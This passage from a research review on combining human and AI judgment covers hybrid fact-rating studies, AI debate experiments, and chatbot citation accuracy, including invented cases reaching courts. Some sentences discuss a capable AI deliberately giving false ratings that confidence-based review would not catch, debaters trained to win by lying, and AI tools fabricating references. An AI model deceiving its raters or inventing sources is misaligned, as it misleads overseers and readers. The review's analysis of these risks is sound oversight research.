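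The results of the final wave give some idea of how much practice matters. This wave drew on the same pool, whose members had by then rated more sentences, some of them for other teams' studies. Without help, individual accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences, unaided accuracy was 74.1%, higher than the 73.3% that people had achieved with evidence in the second wave.

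| Ratings used for the doubtful sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone, no human ratings | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Later test, with evidence | 91.3% |
| Final wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Final wave, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Final wave, with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Final wave, with all of these and confidence | 88.9% |

In the final wave, evidence added 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Practised people working without help scored within a point of the 91.3%, even though the final wave had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority vote less reliable. So practice could account for at least half of the two-point gain, and possibly nearly all of it.

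Practice did not protect people from a misleading assistant. Those who saw its whole output, including verdicts and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the doubtful sentences, significantly less than the 74.1% for people without help. Practiced people could judge more of the sentences correctly by themselves, so the assistant had more room to lower their accuracy. Hybridization still produced better ratings than the AI alone, but it would have worked better if people had not seen the assistant's output.

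The study did not follow the same individuals through all the waves, so some of the improvement may not be due to learning. The average would also rise if people who were good at the task were more likely to come back. Either way, an assistant that helps newcomers may be useless or harmful to the people who do the work a few months later, and testing people in a single session would not show this.

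### Later tests of the same division of labour

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) independently tested a similar method at MIT and the Wharton School. Their participants judged statements drawn from Wikipedia and could search the web. The only AI help they received was GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. GPT-4o had no web access. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true.

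If *x* is the AI's estimate, choosing the likelier answer is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the share of such statements that people judge correctly when they see the estimate. People should decide a case when

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*),

and the AI should decide it otherwise. The rule needs no theory of how people think, because *V*(*x*) already includes the effects of their biases and effort.

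Agarwal and colleagues measured *V*(*x*), people's accuracy when the AI gives a statement probability *x* of being true, with 1,501 people. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so it made sense to leave those statements to them. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had accepted the answer the AI rated likelier, mainly because they were too confident in their own research, not because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true.

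The researchers then tested several arrangements in a second experiment.

| Who judged the statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the estimate | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI where confident, people without the estimate elsewhere | 74.7% |
| AI where confident, people with the estimate elsewhere | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people raised accuracy by up to 1.6 points over the AI alone, the same gain that Jain and colleagues found with unaided people in their first wave. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements added almost nothing. This is consistent with the finding about quoted evidence, because a quotation may contain the missing fact, while people learn very little from a probability close to 50%.

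Follow-up research has found it hard to obtain such gains on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers factual questions, long texts, expert knowledge and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of 952 test questions correctly, while the majority answer from people was correct on 49.9%. The best hybrid of human and AI answers scored 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance. The hybrids used the AI's answer for at least 93% of questions, because people were rarely the better choice and the AI's confidence poorly predicted when they were. The researchers left out another set of short factual questions because the AI had answered 98.3% of them correctly.

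In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks on which AI still makes many mistakes, such as judging whether an AI's plan was safe or whether the AI was lying. Across 3,957 items, the majority of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and a version of Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The majority was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of all items, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have scored 78.0%.

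Some of this potential gain may be luck, since a coin toss would be right in half the cases an AI gets wrong when there are only two possible answers. Shi and colleagues did not achieve the gain in practice. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of ratings, and even with the best rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

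Help from the AI also made people worse at catching its errors. In one condition, they saw the model's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short argument. They were right on 20.6% of the items that the model got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people without help. In another condition, which used Google's Gemini, the AI divided the task into smaller questions and answered most of them itself. People were right on 21.8% of the items that the AI got wrong, compared with 36.2% without help.

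None of these three studies tested quoted evidence without an answer, the condition that had worked best in Google DeepMind's tests. The closest is CSIRO's *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared passages with explanations but had no group without supporting text.

### Whether people should still do the rating

Jain and colleagues give three reasons for keeping people involved as AI improves. First, AI performance is uneven, so people may remain better at some cases even in fields where AI is better on average. A combination of human and AI raters may also be harder to deceive than either alone, because an AI trained to satisfy one kind of rater learns that rater's weaknesses. Second, human values change, and only people can say what they want in a new situation. Third, a sufficiently capable AI might deliberately give false ratings, whereas societies have long experience of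 guarding against dishonest people. The researchers also note that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight.

The argument about values is weak for fact-checking, because whether strawberries contain vitamin C does not depend on what anyone wants. It applies better to judgments of tone or harm, but people disagree about those. *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment* announces a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million, which researchers on this project left Google DeepMind to found. The announcement argues that, for many years, people will have strengths that AI lacks. One reader replied that reasonable people would disagree about some of the cases the nonprofit plans to study, such as cultural bias and dependence on AI companions. A majority vote on such a case shows which opinion is more common, but may not show that the minority or the AI was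 mistaken.

The case for replacing human raters on factual questions has become stronger since Google DeepMind's experiments. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o in their study with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 with web access. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. The best division of work would still leave 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with an estimated 2.3 for GPT-4o. Even the 0.4-point gain may be an overestimate. It assumes that people would judge the statements that are difficult for GPT-5.6 Sol as accurately as they judged those that were difficult for GPT-4o, but the statements that are difficult for the newer model are probably harder for people too.

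The new model's true accuracy may also be higher than its score. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that the reference label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all its errors, only about 5% of its answers would be real mistakes, though 20 cases are too few for a reliable figure. Jain and colleagues expect such problems to grow. Once an AI's ratings are as good as those of the experts who provide the reference labels, researchers can no longer tell which is right when the two disagree, or measure whether people add anything.

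Human rating also takes a lot of time. In the test that gave 91.3%, people completed about 15 ratings an hour. At six ratings each, the 280 doubtful sentences would take roughly 113 hours. That work gave about 67 more correct ratings than the AI would have given, or one for about every 1.7 hours. This may be reasonable for a set of sentences that a company will use for years to test its models, but it is far too slow for checking everyday chatbot answers.

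The possibility of deliberate false ratings is a better reason to keep people involved, but confidence-based hybridization offers little protection against it. An AI could hide a falsehood by rating it accurate in every sample, and no person would then see the sentence. Consistent but unintentional mistakes also go unseen, as about 125 did in the Google DeepMind set. To find either kind, people would have to check a random selection of the confident ratings as well. Ordinary participants would not be suitable, because they were less accurate than the AI on those sentences and would often change correct ratings to wrong ones. The company would need raters with the same training as those who provided the reference labels, and enough time to look for evidence themselves.

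## Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

Someone who reads one AI's explanation gets only one side of the case, and often accepts the explanation even when it is wrong. In an AI debate, a second system argues for the opposite answer and criticises the first system's reasoning, and a person decides which side is right. That person may know little about the subject, but has to recognise which argument better withstands criticism.

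### Why a debate might expose falsehoods

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between two AI systems as a way to train them safely. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system for winning, so each gains by showing the judge the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This is plausible because the opponent needs only one objection that the judge can understand to defeat a false case.

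Suppose the judge picks the truth with probability *q* when one system defends the truth and the other defends a falsehood, and that two systems giving the same answer each win half the time. Against a truthful opponent, a system wins half the time if it tells the truth and 1 − *q* of the time if it lies. Against a lying opponent, it wins *q* of the time if it tells the truth and half the time if it lies. Telling the truth therefore wins more often against either opponent if *q* is above one half. If *q* is below one half, lying wins more often, and training would produce more convincing lies.

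*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a compelling lie may win some debates, such as one over which of two immigration policies is better. A false argument can also be so intricate that neither the opponent nor the judge finds the flaw. A rebuttal may not help a reader who can't check it, as with the two rankings of Joe Torre's wins that ChatGPT attributed to Wikipedia.

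### A test with COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge true and false claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half were sceptical. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, took part in a session with AI, and then answered again. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In another 448, a single copy argued for one side, which was the wrong one about half the time. Both kinds of session had three rounds, included citations and a chance for the participant to ask questions, and took about 11 minutes on average.

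One claim was that most patients who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies, and the participant at first thought it was false. In the first round, the system defending the claim cited a newspaper report that nearly everyone who caught the virus developed antibodies. Its opponent cited a study in which some patients had undetectable levels, although 94% had higher levels than uninfected people. The participant asked whether antibodies could last for decades, as the first system had said. In its next turn, that system pointed out that the opponent's 94% figure supported the claim. The participant eventually changed the answer to "true", and their confidence rose from 61 to 85 out of 100.

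| Participants | Debate: before and after | Single adviser: before and after | Difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Rahman and colleagues give the differences in the last column as 10%, 15.2% and 4.7%. These are percentage points; the relative gains would be about 17%, 27% and 7%. The differences compare the debates with the single adviser, so they don't measure how much the debates improved people's answers, which was about seven points in both groups. The debates' advantage was larger for people with mainstream beliefs because the single adviser made their answers worse, while sceptical people's answers improved with it. The difference of 4.7 points could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.2).

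The single adviser was a weak competitor because it was so often wrong. By calculation from the paper's breakdown of the sessions, people ended with the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser argued for it and 37% of the time when it argued against it. These figures are close to the 87% and 35% that Si and colleagues found for right and wrong explanations. If an adviser is right in a share *p* of cases and people respond in the same way, their average accuracy is

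0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*),

which reaches the debate's 70.1% when *p* is about 70%. An adviser that was right more often than this would give a better average than debate, but would still mislead people whenever it was wrong.

Debate made people less likely to abandon a correct answer. Participants with mainstream beliefs did so in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of sessions with the adviser. Their confidence was also better calibrated after debates. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and constant 50% confidence scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with the adviser, so even after a debate, their confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%.

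Some of the apparent errors may come from doubtful labels. For example, the researchers' data set marks as false the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. One system cited a study in which 43% of male blood donors and 29% of female donors had plasma rich in antibodies. The other conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first but argued that women's last longer. The participant switched from "false" to "true", which counts as an error but was reasonable given the evidence presented.

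### A larger experiment in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person read only one debate, with three rounds of up to 100 words per side, and could not ask questions. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has developed a reliable supersonic aircraft.

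In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, one system defended the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The other defended the false statement that the government had supported exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. In the first round, the system defending the true statement cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers had instructed each side to keep to a consistent general position, so the opponent had to deny that any working supersonic airliner existed.

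Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The 16-point increase after debates probably overstates the effect, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. It finished only nine points above the adviser group, a difference that could be due to chance with so few people.

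Two other groups, with 127 and 105 people, also read debates and answered again before discussing them. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is a smaller but more reliable gain than the headline figure. People still chose the false statement about four times in ten, so this method is far from dependable for checking a text.

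Combining people's judgments helped more than having them discuss the debate. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their answers as votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. In the experiment where people discussed the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

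The researchers also had AI models judge the debates. When the models were not instructed what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models' training had probably already covered the relevant facts, so the debates gave them less new information than they gave people. The researchers also suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are more capable than the judge, but not by too much.

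Both explanations are tentative, and the title exaggerates the contrast. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs, the models' starting accuracy fell to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, which is about the same as the combined human gain, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

### Why other experiments found no benefit

Several earlier experiments found that opposing arguments didn't help people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people had 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some saw only the story, some also saw short quotations from it, and some saw both plus an argument for each of two answers. Professional writers wrote the arguments and chose the quotations. People did best with the story and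 quotations, and worst with the story alone.

The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because neither side could respond to the other. In a follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment. People were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had the opening arguments, and 72.2% when the counter-arguments were added. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study provides no evidence that a second round helps. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) likewise found that AI judges were equally accurate with one round and two.

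A better explanation is that people in the unsuccessful experiments already had access to the evidence. The table shows how much the arguments changed accuracy compared with doing the same task without them.

| Experiment | Rounds | Evidence available without the arguments | Effect of the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, first study | 1 | Story and quotations | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, second study | 2 | Story and quotations | About −2 to −3 points, not significant |
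| Jain and colleagues | 1 | Web search | No clear gain |
| Si and colleagues | 1 | None provided | About +10 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | 3 | None provided | +7 points |
| Carro and colleagues, combined | 3 | None provided | +10 points |

The figure for Si and colleagues compares people who saw only the claim with the overall average for two-sided explanations, calculated from the two accuracies given earlier. One round of opposing arguments therefore helped about as much as three rounds did in the later studies. The result looked disappointing because the researchers also compared it with source passages, which helped slightly more. In a similar comparison by Jain and colleagues, opposing arguments did significantly worse than search results with quoted evidence (*p* = 0.003).

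The experiments in the table used different tasks and methods. The last two compared people's answers before and after a debate instead of comparing separate groups. Some people might have improved simply by thinking again, although those who spent the time with a single adviser did not improve on average. The pattern also fits *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where debaters quoted from a text that the judge could not see, and debate did better than a single adviser.

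Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues included a group that read the relevant sources without the arguments. Their debates may have helped mainly by bringing facts to people's attention, such as Concorde's years in service. If so, a few well-chosen quotations might have worked as well in much less than 11 minutes. A debate could still help by bringing out evidence that an ordinary search would miss, because each side has a reason to look for what the other left out. None of these experiments tested that directly.

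People's prior beliefs also affect the result. In the combined data from Carro and colleagues, people who began with a mistaken general belief improved by 16 points, compared with about 6 points for the others. But they started so low that they still chose the true statement only 44% of the time after the debate, compared with 70% for people whose general belief was correct. If the first group were the judges, *q* would be below one half, and a system trained to win would win more often by arguing for the popular mistake.

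### Making a settled fact look disputed

Giving both sides equal space can suggest that they have equally good evidence, even when one is plainly wrong. A reader who was sure that astronomers have photographed a black hole might start to doubt it after reading a competent argument that they have not.

The experiments are somewhat reassuring. Rahman and colleagues found that debates moved people's confidence toward the truth on average, among both mainstream and sceptical participants. In the combined data from Carro and colleagues, 58 people switched from the false statement to the true one and 25 switched the other way. But about half of the participants in that data were wrong to begin with, whereas most readers are already right about a well-known fact.

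Of the 167 people who began with the wrong answer, 35% switched to the right one, and of the 157 who began with the right answer, 16% switched to the wrong one. If *a* is the share of readers who are right beforehand, a debate with the same effects changes average accuracy by

0.35(1 − *a*) − 0.16*a*,

which is negative when *a* is above about 69%. The figures for participants with mainstream beliefs in the COVID-19 experiment put the limit at about 76%. If 95% of readers already knew a fact, a debate with the first set of effects would reduce that to about 82%.

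This objection may be too pessimistic, because people should hold on to familiar facts more firmly than to guesses about obscure ones. But in the COVID-19 experiment, people who had been right and at least 70% confident still gave up their answer about 13% of the time after a debate. That is a good reason not to attach debates to every claim in a text. Debates are better suited to questions on which readers know little or are often mistaken, which an assistant would need some way to identify.

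An assistant could also decline to argue for a side that has no good case. ChatGPT sometimes did this by accident in the experiment by Si and colleagues, giving the same answer in both explanations although it had been asked to argue for opposite ones. People noticed the agreement and usually adopted the shared answer. Carro and colleagues prevented their debaters from converging, which made the two positions easier to compare but removed a useful sign that one of them was indefensible. None of the experiments measured whether people thought experts disagreed about a claim, so the results don't show how often readers came away with the right answer but a false impression of controversy.

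## Citations and links to sources

Many chatbots and AI search products cite sources, usually by placing a number or link to a document after a statement. Citations offer a quicker way to check a claim than an 11-minute debate. A citation contains no verdict and, unlike the passages in the CSIRO experiment, usually no text from the source. It helps only if the source supports the claim and the reader opens the source to check.

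### Where the citations come from

Many systems retrieve documents first, and the model marks which document each statement is based on as it writes. Other systems write the answer first and then search for sources. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues built a simple system of the second kind. ChatGPT answered a question, then a program shortened the answer to three sentences, sent them to Google, and used the top results as citations. Pages found this way are on the same subject as the answer but may not contain its claims.

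A chatbot can also produce references without searching, by predicting a plausible author, title and journal. The librarian Aaron Tay traces almost all the invented references in recent research papers to general-purpose chatbots used in this way. Tay says that academic search tools such as Consensus and Elicit almost never invent a reference, but they do cite real papers for claims the papers do not support.

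A citation can therefore fail in three ways:

| Failure | Example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A legal brief cites a decision that no court ever made | Look up the reference |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | A summary credits Illingworth's poetry study with a 27% gain in memory | Read the source |
| The source supports only part of the claim | A page confirms that one spacecraft has visited Neptune but does not mention the planet's moons | Split the claim and look for each part |

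Searching before writing prevents most invented sources, because the links come from real search results. It is less effective against unsupported and partly supported claims. The model may misread a document, or add a detail to a sentence that otherwise follows the source. The citation at the end of the sentence then seems to cover the added detail too.

### How often sources support the claims

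Audits of citations can measure the share of citations that support their sentence, which a product can improve by citing less, or the share of all sentences that have a supporting citation. For example, if an answer has ten sentences, six of them have one citation each, and five of those citations support their sentence, then 83% of the citations are sound but only half the sentences have support.

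Liu and others found in 2023 that answers from early AI search engines often contained inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, according to Kim, Vaughan and colleagues in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Specialised products with their own document collections also had problems. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, in which leading legal research tools that retrieve sources hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

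A more recent test, HalluHard, separates invented sources from unsupported content. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, researchers in Switzerland and Germany wrote 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The best system they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, and in about 60% without search.

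On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 without search cited sources that failed the existence check 38.6% of the time, and 83.9% of the time it failed the check that the source contained what the model attributed to it. With search, these rates fell to 7% and 29.5%. Search reduced reference errors by about four fifths, but content errors by only about two thirds. If both rates are shares of the same claims, at least 22.5% of the claims made with search cited a real source that did not contain the attributed content.

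Claude Opus 4.5 is a year old, so these rates do not describe a current chatbot. The pattern is more likely to last than the rates are. Once search makes invented sources rare, readers can find most of the remaining failures only by reading the sources.

Checking citations is a lot of work with deep-research tools, which search at length and write long reports with many citations. FirstPrinciples, which develops a system that writes research reports, audited two configurations of it, covering 3,293 and 4,611 pairs of a claim and its citation. The company sorted the pairs by whether the source supported the claim, contradicted it or was insufficient. In both configurations, supported pairs were the most common and contradictions were relatively rare. The source's abstract was enough to settle most pairs, but a smaller share needed the full text, typically because the claim concerned a specific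 experimental result or numerical bound. This suggests that someone who reads only abstracts could not settle many of the most specific claims. A developer's audit of its own product is weaker evidence than an independent audit.

### Citations and readers' trust

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues tested how citations affect trust by letting 303 people ask ChatGPT any ten questions. Participants saw either no citations, one or five, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the program replaced the real links with random ones from earlier participants' questions.

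Answers without citations had an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, a relevant citation raised trust ratings by 0.39 points, and replacing it with a random one lowered them by 0.27, so random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than none. A rough calculation from the number and spread of the ratings gives this difference a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person gave ten ratings and one person's ratings tend to be alike.

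Of the 197 people whose answers included citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least one. But people checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). "Checking" meant moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, so the experiment does not show how many people read a source. Among people who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one per answer. Having more citations gave people more to be curious about, but it also made it easier to move the mouse over one by accident.

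When people checked an answer's random citations, they gave it an average rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. They may have noticed that the cited address was unrelated to the answer, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues found that people had less trust in the answers they checked. People's ratings of the next few answers did not fall, so if they noticed the mismatch, it did not lower their opinion of the chatbot.

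The study did not record whether the answers were true, so it cannot show whether the extra trust was over-reliance or a reasonable response to mostly correct answers.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Kim and colleagues measured participants' accuracy as well as their trust. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional AI called Theta, half of which were wrong. Some responses came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The researchers prepared the explanations with ChatGPT and took the links from the AI search engine Perplexity. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

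| What people saw | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The low figures on the right are partly due to the choice of questions. For each question, fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers were often the ones that people already found more plausible.

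Sources helped people whether Theta was right or wrong, while explanations helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. But most chatbots explain their answers, and adding sources to an explanation raised people's accuracy on the wrong answers by only 5.9 points, compared with 10 points when they had no explanation.

If *p* is the share of answers that are right, people's average accuracy is

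- with sources only: 0.734*p* + 0.318(1 − *p*)
- with sources and an explanation: 0.799*p* + 0.231(1 − *p*).

The two averages are equal when *p* is about 57%. If a chatbot is right more often than this, including the explanation would raise readers' average but leave more errors undetected. The comparisons of explanations with passages show the same conflict, although the averages there are equal at a higher value of *p*.

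Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them. Participants opened a source for about 26% of these answers. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not. Participants chose whether to open sources, so the sources may not explain all of this difference.

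Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, sources raised confidence in the final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Designers can also produce this effect with source icons.

These conditions favoured citations, because all the sources were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. If links were as unreliable as those in HalluHard, readers might gain the same confidence but be less likely to find the error. But people may check more when they care about the result or know that someone is watching. In a preliminary study, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT opened sources 63.8% of the time.

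People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. For example, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with those three answers 69.7% of the time and with the other nine 83.3% of the time. With only three questions in the first group, the difference may be due more to the questions than to the contradictions. But Si and colleagues also found that contradictions helped people resist wrong explanations.

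### Invented cases in court

When a lawyer cites a case to show that an earlier court decided something relevant, the judge and the opposing side can look it up. Lawyers have a professional duty to do the same before filing, but invented cases still reach the courts. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes the New York case of *LeTennier*, in which the defendant's lawyer was told that the filings contained fake cases but did not correct them and went on to cite more. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the misconduct involving hallucinations. It also made the lawyer and the defendant pay $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal.

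Judges can make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge's temporary restraining order in a challenge to Mississippi's restrictions on teaching about diversity in public schools. The order cited a nonexistent appellate decision, misidentified parties, included fabricated excerpts of legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The court admitted that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool but called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, set aside a preliminary injunction in the case and reassigned the case to another judge.

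An AI answer to an ordinary web search can also contain an invented case. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent in England's High Court (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

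The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions involving AI-hallucinated content, mostly fake citations. According to the software vendor Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. An earlier version listed 1,352. Charlotin says the database does not try to track every fake citation or use of AI in court. The total therefore omits fabrications that nobody noticed, and it can't show what share of filings contain one. It may also grow because judges and opposing parties have learned to check filings for fabrications.

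National counts show a similar rise. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 284 Canadian decisions on problematic uses of AI by 4 November 2026, including 230 in which someone cited nonexistent cases. There were 8 such decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 from January to late September 2026. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by late October.

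In Canada, 83% of the decisions examined involved people representing themselves. The chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court said in August that their filings had become better written but contained more fictitious references, which courts must now check one by one. Judges can no longer rely on clumsy writing to tell which filings to doubt.

Legal citations still need checking, even with better models. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its legal citations in tests, a statistically significant increase after a large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one invented case would be 49% in a document with 10 citations and 74% in a document with 20. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones, which take longer to look up.

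### What a citation checker can catch

Software can do the routine work of looking up references. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) presents a free web tool that tests whether academic references exist, and Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces one for lawyers. Such tools are valuable because people are poor at spotting invented references by eye. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which analyzes about 300 computational linguistics conference papers containing invented references, concludes that only readers with expertise close to the cited work are likely to notice them.

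Even a researcher who knows the problem well can miss a fabricated citation. Fortune (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, who develops healthcare AI at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a paper. The tool inserted a fabricated source, and Topaz learned of it only when the journal asked about the reference.

Topaz later led large audits of published papers. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) describes one that covered 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. A program checked the 21.6 million references that had a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and classified 1,135 as fabricated because it could not find their titles online. Two experts reviewed 400 of these and confirmed 85.8%. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from about 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in early 2026.

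If the sample is representative, the program raised about 160 false alarms among 21.6 million references. Checkers can do much worse when references are untidy. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. Most of the references that had looked suspicious were real, but had mismatched database records, valid variants or ordinary citation mistakes. A checker that requires an exact match will flag a real paper if its title is misspelt, but one that allows loose matches may accept an invented paper that resembles a real one.

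A review by LawNext (2025) found that the legal checker CiteCheck AI caught fake cases but did not check statutes, regulations or law review articles. A tool with these limits could have found the nonexistent decision in the Mississippi order, but not the fabricated legislation or the fictitious witnesses.

A bigger gap is that a real source may not support the claim it is cited for. Illingworth's paper exists, so the claim that it proved a 27% gain in memory would pass any check that only confirms the paper exists. The law firm Gordon Rees has had both problems. According to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs* (2026), the firm admitted to filing a brief full of hallucinations, and two months later received a reprimand for citations that "do not support the specific explanatory phrase". A checker that puts a green tick beside every existing case could make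 citations like these look more reliable than they are.

Some AI systems also try to judge whether a source supports a claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tests how well AI can detect false legal citations, using a classification of errors found in real filings and 1,300 excerpts from briefs with planted errors. Judging support requires interpreting the source, so readers may rely too much on the system's verdict, as they may with any other. Checking that a source exists is simpler, and a developer or publisher can do it before anyone reads the text. The Columbia team recommends automatic checks when authors submit a paper. Readers could then spend their time checking whether the sources support the claims.

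### Making the source quicker to check

In Kim and colleagues' study, participants who opened a source spent about 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who did not. If one cited claim in 20 lacks support and each check takes a minute, a reader will find one unsupported claim about every 20 minutes. If each check takes ten seconds, the reader will find one about every three minutes and 20 seconds.

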